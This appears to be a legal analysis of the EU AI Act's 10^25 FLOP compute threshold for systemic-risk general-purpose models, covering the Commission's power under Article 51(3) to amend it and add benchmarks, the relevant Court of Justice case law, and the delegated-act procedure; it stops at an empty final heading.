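# The European Commission's power to revise the AI Act's compute threshold and add benchmarks for systemic risk

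## Systemic-risk models and the compute threshold in the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024. Its chapter on general-purpose AI models covers the large models on which products such as ChatGPT run. Anyone who supplies such a model in the Union has some transparency duties. Suppliers of the most advanced models have heavier duties, because the Act treats those models as a source of systemic risk, roughly harm that can spread across the Union's market or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter class if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The legislators expected this threshold to become outdated, and in Article 51(3) they directed the European Commission, the Union's executive, to change it when necessary and to add other measures of capability.

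### General-purpose models and training compute

The *Article 3* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many downstream products. A language model that drafts letters, writes code and translates would qualify, but a model that only finds tumours in scans would not. The definition also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Because the definition contains no number, the Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb, which its *General FAQ* summarises. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the figure for systemic risk, and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

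Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) as it processes data. Each adjustment requires a great many multiplications and additions, and the total number of these operations is the model's training compute. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), named after the format in which computers usually store numbers with fractions. 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations. The European Commission's questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros.

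The recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, give part of the reason the AI Act counts training operations when the concern is what a model can do. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page says that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only once it is on the market, and that training compute was, at the time of writing, "one of the relevant approximations" for those capabilities. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 112 Notification of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* adds that developers have to reserve computing capacity in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

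*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes further practical advantages of using compute. A cloud provider could check a compute figure without seeing the developer's proprietary methods. Compute also rises with spending, so a compute threshold applies mainly to the firms with the most money.

The evidence that compute tracks capability is stronger for text prediction than for the practical tasks that concern regulators. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison by Epoch AI of 231 language models, in which larger training runs achieved lower error at predicting the next piece of text, a type of regularity known as a scaling law. Compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks, though the correlation is still usable for forecasts, and it is an unreliable guide to performance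 on any single task. Techniques applied after the main training run can improve particular skills with modest resources, and better methods keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. The study still rates compute as the best proxy available before a model's release. That seems fair if the threshold is used to select which models a regulator should examine, but compute would be a poor measure of how dangerous any one model is.

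### The routes into the systemic-risk class

The Act bases its stricter class of models on high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises whenever someone builds a better model. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the Union market because of the model's reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies and products that use the model. The European Commission's examples include easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models.

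Models are classified under Article 51, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model is classified as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and indicators (other measurable signs). Article 51(2) presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so nobody has to test it first. A model trained with less compute could still qualify under Article 51(1)(a), but someone would have to show that it has high-impact capabilities.

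The other route, Article 51(1)(b), runs through a decision of the Commission about one particular model. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those under point (a), having regard to the criteria in Annex XIII. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces them in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*:

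- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens (the fragments into which a language model divides text);
- (c) the training compute, in FLOP or as estimated from the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy, its scalability, its adaptability to new tasks and the tools it can use;
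- (f) whether it has a high impact on the internal market through its reach, which the Commission must presume once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The presumption in (f) applies only to that criterion. A model with 10,000 business customers is not classified as a systemic-risk model for that reason alone, since Recital 111 provides for an overall assessment.

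The definition is relative to the most advanced models, but the compute threshold is a fixed number, so the two diverge as the field advances. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, it increases tenfold in about a year and a half.

### Where 10^25 came from

The compute threshold was a late addition to the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, but by November 2023 the two legislators, the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments, still disagreed on how to regulate large models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* ranks this issue among the most contentious and heavily lobbied of the negotiations. On 28 November, Spain, then holding the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a compromise, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation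 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It contained most of what is now Article 51, but set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the final figure. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy did not support the Spanish approach, days before what might be the last round of talks on 6 December.

By 7 December the threshold had dropped to 10^25 FLOP. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news outlet Euractiv on a compromise document that automatically placed models above this figure in the systemic class. The political agreement followed on 8 December. It is unclear why the negotiators divided the number by ten, but Erben and colleagues infer that 10^25 was likely meant to catch models as capable as the most advanced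 ones of the time. That fits what Hacker (2023), a legal scholar, wrote the day after the deal. He thought even the lower threshold was too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it.

Two other things changed between the Spanish draft and the final Act. The draft let the Commission update the thresholds by implementing acts, which the presidency preferred because they involve national governments more closely than other secondary legislation does; the final text uses delegated acts. The draft also presumed that a model with 10,000 registered business users in the Union belonged to the class, regardless of its training compute. The final Act moved that test into Annex XIII, where it is one of seven criteria.

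*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) criticises this narrower focus. It sees no reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output should count as systemic only when the most advanced models produce it, and argues that a small model embedded deep in critical infrastructure may matter more than a huge one that few institutions use. The paper favours the approach of the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms, which imposes its systemic-risk duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. This is a strong objection to the definition in Article 3(65), but a weaker one to the compute threshold, because the threshold is meant to identify models near the frontier and improving it would not resolve the objection.

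### One model through the procedure

An imaginary company plans to train a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and then publish its weights (the trained parameters) under an open licence. The main training run will use 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and generating synthetic data and fine-tuning will use the rest. All of it counts, because Recital 111 includes the work done before deployment to improve the model's capabilities, so the total is three times the threshold.

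The company's management approves the computing budget on 1 March. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after its model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. If the approved budget makes it certain that the model will meet the condition, the company has until 15 March. That deadline may fall before training starts, since Erben and colleagues estimate that developers usually have sufficient certainty one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. The notification goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Recital 112 treats early notice as especially important for open releases like this one, because safeguards are harder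 to impose once the weights are public. If the company does not notify the Commission, the Commission may still designate the model after learning of it by other means.

When it notifies the Commission, the company may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It must sufficiently substantiate this argument, and it bears the burden of proof. In mid-March the company has no finished model to test, so any argument it makes about capability is a forecast. If the arguments are insufficient, the Commission rejects them and the model counts as a systemic-risk model. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

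If the company had planned a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, the presumption would not apply. The Commission could still designate the model under the Annex XIII criteria. The company could then request a reassessment after six months, on objective, detailed and new grounds, and again six months after a refusal. By its wording, Article 52(5) allows these requests only for models that the Commission has designated, not for a model classified through the presumption after its provider failed to rebut it.

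If the rebuttal fails, the model goes on the list of systemic-risk models that the Commission must publish and keep current, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for all providers of general-purpose models: technical documentation for the authorities, information for firms that build on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law, and a public summary of the training content. Releasing a model under an open licence normally removes the first two duties, but the provider loses this exemption if the model is classified as a systemic risk.

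Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out further duties. The company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level from the model's development, release or use. It must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. Under Recital 114, the company should carry out the necessary evaluations particularly before the first release, which is important for a company that cannot recall published weights. The company can show compliance by following a code of practice or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate.

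The Commission can fine a provider that fails to meet these duties, whether intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, while the maximum for a company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. The Commission must first disclose its preliminary findings and hear the company, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only a year later. Those powers also allow it to demand access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, and make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office says its first choice is technical dialogue with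 providers.

### The provision for changing the number

All of this followed because the model's training compute, 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, exceeded the threshold of 10^25. If the Spanish draft's threshold of 10^26 had been kept, the same model would have owed none of the extra duties unless someone had shown that its capabilities or impact warranted them. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" (binding measures that amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law) to amend the thresholds in Article 51(1) and (2) and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. It must do so in light of technological developments, such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". In the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, the threshold is still 10^25.

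## What the Commission may change and what only the legislature may

The Commission can amend part of the AI Act itself through a delegated act. Any other change to the text needs a new law, which the Commission proposes and on which the European Parliament and the Council must agree. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows delegated acts on two conditions. The law that grants the power must explicitly define the power's objectives, content, scope and duration, and the power may cover only non-essential elements of that law. The essential elements, broadly its political choices, stay with Parliament and Council. Article 97 of the AI Act sets the duration at five years from 1 August 2024, renewed automatically unless Parliament or Council objects. The objectives, content and scope must be drawn from Article 51(3), which is a single long, loosely drafted sentence.

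### A duty with a condition attached

Article 51(3) begins "The Commission shall adopt delegated acts", and in EU legislation "shall" normally expresses an obligation. By contrast, under Articles 52(4) and 53(5) the Commission "is empowered to adopt" delegated acts, which leaves it free not to. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an analysis from the law firm Pinsent Masons, accordingly describes Article 51(3) as a statutory duty. In its questions and answers, the Commission wrote only that it "may update the threshold".

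Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission itself judges when that is. The Digital Services Act leaves much less to judgement. Under that law, the Commission must adjust the figure of 45 million users whenever the Union's population changes by at least 5%, and must set the new figure at 10% of the population. Anyone with census data can check whether the duty has arisen and what it requires. Article 51(3) sets no formula, date or review interval. It is best read as a real duty whose trigger depends on a technical assessment, so a court could fault the Commission for inaction only in a fairly clear case. It would probably be clear enough if the Commission publicly found the threshold out of date and then did nothing for years.

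The condition also leaves the direction of change open. Article 51(3) gives two examples of relevant technological developments, and they support opposite changes. Algorithmic improvements let a developer reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more firms cross 10^25 with models that are no longer among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise it. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, described both problems to Out-Law in spring 2025. He said that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that less compute could also yield frontier capabilities. The Commission could accept both points and still justify raising the threshold, lowering it, or keeping it and adding benchmarks.

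The Commission's reasons for changing the threshold would still have to concern the state of the art. Out-Law noted that a higher threshold would suit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, but Article 51(3) does not list lower compliance costs as a ground for amendment. Recital 111 is slightly wider because it refers to "technological and industrial changes", which would include the spread of very large training runs across the industry. However, a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot add to it. Whatever its political motive, the Commission would therefore have to show how the new number tracked the most advanced models.

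### The missing threshold in paragraph 1

The Commission may amend "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2". Paragraph 2 contains one number, 10^25, but paragraph 1 contains none. Point (a) of paragraph 1 refers to high-impact capabilities and point (b) to a Commission decision. An earlier draft helps to explain the mismatch. In Algolia's *Article 52a*, an unofficial copy of the provision under its old number, the power covered "the thresholds listed in the paragraphs above", without specifying which paragraphs contained thresholds. A later version replaced that phrase with exact paragraph numbers, and so refers to thresholds in paragraph 1 that do not exist.

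The plural may date back to the Spanish draft, where it made sense because there was a presumption for business users as well as one for compute. The negotiators may simply have left it in when they moved the user figure to Annex XIII. This is a guess based on the order of the drafts.

Article 51(3)'s mention of paragraph 1 is best read as adding nothing, so that the compute figure is the only threshold the Commission may amend under Article 51(3). Two parts of paragraph 1 might count as thresholds in a looser sense. The first is the standard of high-impact capabilities. Amending it would let the Commission decide afresh which kind of model the stricter rules are for, but the standard is defined in Article 3(64), which Article 51(3) does not open to amendment. The second is the figure of 10,000 business users, which paragraph 1(b) includes by referring to Annex XIII. Point (b) did not refer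 to the Annex in the draft that Algolia reproduces, and in the final Act the Commission has a separate power to amend the Annex under Article 52(4). The recital that lists all the Commission's delegated powers, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 173*, also suggests that there is only one threshold, because it uses the singular in "the threshold, benchmarks and indicators".

### Supplementing benchmarks that the Act does not list

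Article 51(3) also lets the Commission "supplement benchmarks and indicators". The Act names no specific test or score. It mentions only "indicators and benchmarks" in paragraph 1(a) and, in general terms, benchmarks and evaluations in Annex XIII. However, "supplement" has a technical meaning in Article 290 TFEU that does not require an existing list.

The Court of Justice distinguished supplementing a law from amending it in *Parliament v Commission* (case C-286/14), decided on 17 March 2016. The dispute concerned the Connecting Europe Facility, a fund for cross-border infrastructure. Its founding regulation empowered the Commission to adopt delegated acts "detailing" the funding priorities for transport, and the Commission used this power to write those details into an annex of the regulation. The Court agreed with Parliament that a power to add detail allowed the Commission only to supplement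 the regulation, and that changing the annex amended it.

The judges held that a power to amend lets the Commission modify or repeal non-essential elements of a law, and that it need not respect the elements it is changing. A power to supplement lets it add detail that the legislators left unspecified, but it must then comply with the whole of the existing law. The legislators must specify which power they are granting, so that the Commission cannot choose for itself. The Commission must also put a supplementing measure in a separate act, because if it wrote the measure into the law, readers could no longer tell the legal basis for that part of the text. The Commission complied with the ruling within four months by adopting a separate act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1649* (2016).

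Whether the Commission amends the AI Act or supplements it determines where a change must go, although Parliament and Council have the same right to object to either kind of delegated act. Under Article 51(3), the Commission may amend the compute figure, and the new figure then appears in Article 51(2). It may supplement the benchmarks, and any list of tests and scores then belongs in a separate regulation that must be consistent with the Act as it stands. Recital 173 makes this distinction less clear because its wording also covers amending the benchmarks, but Article 51 contains no specific benchmark that the Commission could amend.

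It is less clear whether a benchmark score could create a presumption of its own. The European Commission seems to think it has some room to allow this. It wrote that the threshold's value could be adjusted "and/or additional thresholds introduced", but did not specify what the additional thresholds would measure. Recital 111 gives this some support, since the legislators expected benchmarks and indicators to supplement the compute figure, and wanted both thresholds and benchmarks to be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Article 51(3) ends by requiring "these thresholds" to reflect the state of the art, and because the phrase comes straight after the mention of benchmarks, one can read it as including benchmark scores.

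The objection to a benchmark-based presumption is that the only presumption in Article 51, in paragraph 2, concerns compute. If the Commission amended paragraph 2 to presume that a model has high-impact capabilities when it scores above 80% on some test, it would be using a power to amend listed thresholds to add an unlisted one. If it put the same presumption in a separate act, it would be using a power to fill in details to create a new legal consequence, a shift in the burden of proof. Both approaches would be hard to reconcile with the 2016 judgment.

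The Commission could get most of the same effect in a way that is less open to challenge. Paragraph 1(a) covers any model with high-impact capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools", and a delegated act could specify that a given score on a given test is such an evaluation. A model that reached the score would then meet the condition in paragraph 1(a) directly. Its provider would have to notify the Commission, because the duty to notify in Article 52(1) depends on that condition, not on compute as such. The provider would keep its right of rebuttal.

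Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification under Article 51, since one of the most advanced models might have near-perfect safeguards and so pose no systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). If they are right, no capability test could classify a model conclusively, whatever form the Commission gave it. Their reading conflicts with the plain wording of Article 51(1), under which meeting either condition is enough, and the provider's right to rebut already covers models with such safeguards. An additional compute threshold, such as a separate figure for one type of model, would be easier to defend than a benchmark presumption because Article 51(2) already uses compute.

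### Neighbouring powers and guidelines

Two of the Commission's other delegated powers over general-purpose models are easy to confuse with the power in Article 51(3). One of them, in Article 52(4), allows it to specify and update the designation criteria in Annex XIII, for instance by changing the figure of 10,000 business users. Such a change alone would not move any model into the stricter class.

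Under Article 53(5) the Commission may set out methods for measuring and calculating what providers report in their technical documentation, including training compute and energy consumption, so that the documentation is comparable and verifiable across providers. A delegated act under this power could therefore standardise how providers report their FLOP, but it would not change the threshold.

| Power | Object | Legal effect |
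|---|---|---|
| Article 51(3), to amend | The compute threshold in Article 51(2) | Binding; changes the text of the Act and so the range of models under the presumption |
| Article 51(3), to supplement | Benchmarks and indicators for judging high-impact capabilities | Binding, in a separate act; leaves the text of the Act as it is |
| Article 52(4) | The designation criteria in Annex XIII | Binding; changes what the Commission weighs, but classifies no model by itself |
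| Article 53(5) | Methods for measuring what providers document, such as compute and energy use | Binding; makes figures comparable, but changes no threshold |
| Guidelines | The meaning of terms already in the Act | Not binding on providers or courts; show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act |

Guidelines can still matter a good deal in practice, because they can interpret terms the legislators left vague. Hacker and colleagues report that the guidelines on general-purpose models treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models, so an ordinary ability to generate text or images does not count. A provider who disagrees can dispute this interpretation in court. Guidelines that announced a threshold of 10^26 would contradict Article 51(2), and the courts would have to apply the Act. It is less clear whether the Commission may use guidelines to settle which operations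 count towards the total, because the Act leaves more of that open. Updating the criteria or thresholds for classification is also outside the scope of the code of practice, according to the European Commission.

### Essential elements

The Commission's power depends on more than the wording of Article 51(3), because Parliament and Council are not free to delegate whatever they like. The leading case, *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2012), case C-355/10, concerned patrols at sea. The Schengen Borders Code, the EU law on border controls, allowed "additional measures governing surveillance" that supplemented its non-essential elements. In 2010 the Council used this power to adopt rules for joint operations by the member states. These let border guards stop, board and search ships, seize them, and take the people on board to a third country. A second part, titled "guidelines",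 covered rescue at sea and where to land the people rescued. Parliament had let the measure pass, but then sued, and the Court of Justice annulled all of it.

The Court held that the legislature cannot delegate provisions that require political choices falling within its own responsibilities, and found that these rules required such choices for two reasons. First, the guards' powers could vary significantly depending on how one weighed the conflicting interests, including the sovereignty of the countries whose flags the ships flew. Second, the powers to detain people and seize vessels interfered with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to decide on them itself. The Court also treated the text titled "guidelines" as binding, because it formed part of an operational plan that the participants had to follow.

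The Council and the Commission had also argued that the legislature may decide for itself which elements of a law are essential. The Court of Justice rejected this, holding that the classification must rest on objective factors that judges can review and must take account of the particular field. The case arose under an older procedure for implementing measures, but Article 290 now also reserves essential elements to the legislature. Article 51(3) is therefore not valid merely because Parliament and the Council chose to let the Commission amend the compute threshold. If the number were an essential element, they had no right to delegate the power to change it.

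Delegated powers can still cover important matters. In a 2015 case on visa reciprocity, the Court upheld the Commission's power to suspend visa-free travel for all nationals of a country that demands visas from some EU citizens. The Commission would add a footnote to an annex, which the Court accepted changed the normative content of the law. The dispute was over whether the Commission should use delegated or implementing acts, so the case bears only indirectly on what counts as an essential element.

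The closest comparison with the compute threshold is a dispute about car emissions, which also concerned a numerical limit. The Euro 6 standard, which Parliament and Council set in a 2007 regulation, limits diesel cars to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. After the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars that passed laboratory tests emitted far more on the road, the Commission introduced road tests. Citing statistical and technical uncertainties, it set the ceiling for those tests at 168 milligrams for a transitional period and 120 afterwards, or 2.1 and 1.5 times the limit. Paris, Brussels and Madrid successfully challenged these values before the General Court, which hears such cases at first instance. The court explained in the press release *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities* (2018) that the Euro 6 limits were an essential element of the law and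 that the Commission had no power to change them through correction coefficients.

The Court of Justice set that judgment aside on appeal in January 2022, for a reason unrelated to the number. The Court summarised its reasoning in *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022). EU law left the cities free to restrict traffic in their streets, so the Commission's values did not directly concern them and they had no right to sue. The Court therefore dismissed the actions as inadmissible, without ruling on whether the Commission had exceeded its powers.

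Bobek (2021), the Court's adviser in the case, had addressed that question in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 10 June 2021*. He would have let the cities sue, but the Court disagreed. On the substance, he agreed with the General Court. The Commission conceded that the limit was essential but argued that it had changed only the method of checking compliance. Bobek accepted that test procedures and tolerance factors are non-essential when each is taken in isolation, but thought that sufficiently lenient values could amount to a "surreptitious amendment" of the limit. The Commission also argued that the new rules could not make matters worse, because cars had to pass the road tests in addition to the laboratory tests. Bobek thought this was the wrong comparison, because the legal starting point was full compliance with the limit, however badly manufacturers had complied in fact.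 The opinion is not binding, but a future challenger could use its reasoning.

The 10^25 threshold is arguably essential in the way that 80 milligrams was. It largely decides which companies bear the heavier duties, and the negotiators cut it tenfold in the last days before the deal, which suggests that it is more than a technical detail. Hacker and colleagues treat such thresholds as policy choices that may serve to spare small firms a disproportionate burden or to concentrate enforcement where it is most needed. They also report a constitutional concern raised by another scholar, Palumbo, about how much political discretion the vague idea of systemic risk delegates, and to whom.

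But the Euro 6 limit and the compute threshold serve different purposes. The Euro 6 limit is itself the protection, since it fixes how much pollution is lawful, and the legislators gave the Commission power only over the tests. The compute threshold is evidence of high-impact capabilities, which the legislators defined in Article 3(64). They also made the presumption rebuttable, provided for classification without it, called the figure an "initial threshold" in Recital 111 and told the Commission what any new figure has to reflect. The better view therefore seems to be that the political choice was to place extra duties on the most advanced models, and that the threshold is a means of identifying them. This view supports changes that make the threshold better at identifying those models, but not changes that direct the rules at other models.

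### Three hypothetical acts

Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 is the easiest change to defend. The Act's wording plainly covers it. It does not matter much that the negotiators considered the same figure in 2023 and chose a lower one, because they were setting the threshold for the state of the art at the time.

To raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the Commission would need evidence that models below it generally no longer match the most advanced ones. If the evidence instead showed that several models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP were as capable as the best in the field, the new threshold would exempt models that meet the definition in Article 3(64) from the presumption of systemic risk. Bobek's argument about lenient values would then apply almost unchanged. The Commission could reply that it can still designate those models one by one, but this reply would be weak. Designation requires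 the Commission to make the case against each model, whereas the legislators chose to make providers rebut a presumption when a model's compute is very high.

The Commission would probably exceed its power if it deleted the compute presumption, although there is a respectable argument that it could do so. In the Connecting Europe case, the Court included repeal in the meaning of "amend". If compute stopped being a useful sign of capability, the Commission could claim that no figure reflected the state of the art. But Article 51(3) lets it amend the thresholds, which is narrower than amending paragraph 2, and it must do so "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", which implies that a threshold remains.

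Deleting the threshold would also have larger consequences than any plausible new number. Someone would have to establish high-impact capabilities for each model separately, and providers would lose the one criterion they can check before a model exists. Companies and the public have conflicting interests in who bears the burden of proof and how early supervision begins, and the 2012 judgment reserves the weighing of such interests to the legislature. A threshold of 10^40, far beyond any conceivable training run, would have the same effect as deletion and should fail for the same reasons.

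Replacing the compute figure with a user count has the weakest legal footing. Under such an act, a model with, for example, 45 million users in the Union would count as having high-impact capabilities. User numbers are hardly evidence of what a model can do, since a small, cheap model can reach many people through a popular app. The act would in substance turn a rule about the most advanced models into a rule about the most widely used ones. That may be better policy, but the negotiators dropped a presumption based on business users, so the Commission would be reversing their decision.

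The Commission could lawfully give user numbers more weight. Recital 111 allows for thresholds and benchmarks that take into account how many users a model may affect, so a supplementing act could include user numbers as one indicator alongside evidence of capability. The Commission could also revise the user criteria in Annex XIII, under Article 52(4), for use in designations. It would have to propose a new law to make a large number of users sufficient on its own.

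## How a delegated act is adopted, blocked and challenged

The Commission prepares and adopts a delegated act, and Parliament and the Council then have a fixed period in which either can stop it. The act does not need a vote in favour from either. The rules are on the European Commission's *Article 97* page, as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Most of the practical steps come from an agreement on better law-making that the three institutions signed on 13 April 2016. The Council of the European Union (2015) circulated the text that negotiators had settled in December 2015.

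### Evidence and the scientific panel

Work on a delegated act starts in the AI Office, which the European Commission says continuously monitors technological and industrial developments. The office can commission outside research, as the Joint Research Centre did with the study by Erben and colleagues, and since the summer of 2026 it has also been able to consult the scientific panel.

The Commission announced the appointment of the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Applications had closed the previous September, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The duties for systemic-risk models had already applied for ten months when the panel was appointed. Members serve renewable two-year terms. They may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect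 their independence. Their fields include capability evaluation, cyber offence and compute measurement.

Two of the panel's tasks bear directly on Article 51(3). It advises on the classification of systemic-risk models and helps develop methods for evaluating capabilities, including benchmarks. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members may take up tasks on their own initiative, and the panel's secretariat must publish their opinions unless this would disclose trade secrets or other protected information. The panel could therefore publish a recommendation for a new compute threshold without a request from the AI Office.

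The experts might want providers' private figures to support such a recommendation. A member whom the Commission has appointed to lead a task can request them with the backing of a third of the panel (20 of its 60 members). Once the request is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate, and may refuse it.

The panel can issue a qualified alert by simple majority. Because an alert concerns a particular model, it can lead to that model's designation but not to a new threshold. The panel can influence the threshold but cannot veto a draft act, and Article 97 does not require the Commission to consult the panel. The Commission would still find a published opinion awkward to ignore, because anyone who later challenged the act in court could ask why it had departed from that opinion.

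### From a draft to an adopted act

Before it adopts a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts designated by each member state. Under the 2016 agreement, it sends them the draft in good time and must let them respond again if it later changes the substance. At the end of a meeting or in the follow-up, officials state their conclusions and how they intend to proceed, and the minutes record this. The experts do not vote, whereas implementing acts, which the Spanish draft had proposed, usually go before a committee of national representatives that does.

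Parliament and the Council receive every document at the same time as the national experts and may send their own experts to the meetings, so both should know the draft well before the Commission adopts it. A government that dislikes a new threshold can therefore press for changes while the Commission can still make them.

Under the agreement, consulting companies, researchers and other outsiders is optional, but the Commission normally publishes a draft delegated act on its website for four weeks and invites comments. Anyone can follow an act in a public register run jointly by the three institutions, which, according to EUbusiness, covers every stage from planning to publication.

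The commissioners then adopt the act collectively, and the Commission must notify Parliament and the Council simultaneously. The objection period starts only when both have received the text in all 24 official languages. The agreement also bars the Commission from sending acts between 22 December and 6 January and between 15 July and 20 August. An act adopted in late July would therefore wait about a month before the objection period began.

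### Objection and revocation

Parliament and Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The agreement recommends two months plus two, so the AI Act gives them longer than usual. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, left the periods for Article 51(3) unchanged. It rewrote three paragraphs of Article 97, but the only substantive additions concern new delegated powers elsewhere in the Act, as the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* shows. For machinery, the Omnibus uses the standard two months plus two.

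An objection from either Parliament or the Council is enough to stop an act, but each needs a large majority to object. In Parliament, Article 290 of the Treaty requires a majority of component members, which is 361 of 720, so absences and abstentions in effect count in the Commission's favour. In July 2022, 278 members voted to block a delegated act that classed some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments, but 353 votes were needed at the time and the act survived. In the Council, an objection needs a reinforced qualified majority of at least 20 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. Such objections are rare, but in July 2019 the Council blocked an act on wireless communication between vehicles, although Parliament had voted in April not to object.

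Neither Parliament nor the Council can amend a delegated act. Article 290 only lets them prevent its entry into force or revoke the power behind it. If Parliament thought the threshold should be 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the Commission had adopted 10^26, Parliament could only reject the act, keep 10^25 for the time being and hope for a better proposal. The Commission could then adopt a revised act, which would go through consultation and scrutiny again, or it could propose legislation or drop the matter.

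A list of benchmarks would supplement the AI Act and a new compute figure would amend it, so they belong in separate delegated acts. Parliament could therefore block the benchmarks and let the new figure through.

Either institution can also revoke the delegation at any time, by the same majority as for an objection. Under the 2016 agreement, the revoking institution must inform the other two at least a month before it decides. Revocation takes effect the day after publication, or on a later date set in the decision, and does not affect acts already in force. It is therefore a poor way to fix a bad threshold. If Parliament revoked the power after the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26, that figure would remain in force, and only new legislation could change it because the Commission could no longer do so by delegated act.

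The delegation also comes up for renewal when its first five years end in the summer of 2029. The Commission must report on how it has used the power at least nine months before then, by about the start of November 2028. Parliament or the Council can oppose the renewal until three months before the end of the term, about the start of May 2029.

### A calendar for 2027

The calendar below assumes that the Commission adopts a new threshold on 1 March 2027 and delivers every language version that day. It also assumes that the act is published nine days after scrutiny ends and enters into force on the twentieth day after publication, the Treaty's default when an act names no other date. The first column of dates also assumes that both institutions tell the Commission early, on 14 April, that they will not object.

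| Step | Early clearance | No extension | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption and notification | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March |
| Scrutiny ends | 14 April | 1 June | 1 September |
| Publication | 23 April | 10 June | 10 September |
| Entry into force | 13 May | 30 June | 30 September |
| Days since adoption | 73 | 121 | 213 |

Scrutiny ends early only if Parliament and the Council both clear the act. Some EU laws contain an urgency procedure under which an act applies at once and lapses if either institution objects. The 2016 agreement reserves this procedure for exceptional cases, such as threats to health or safety, and requires the underlying law to provide for it. Article 97 does not provide for it, so even if a sudden advance made the threshold plainly obsolete, a new figure could not apply until both institutions had cleared it or let the scrutiny period run out.

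### How much time delegation saves

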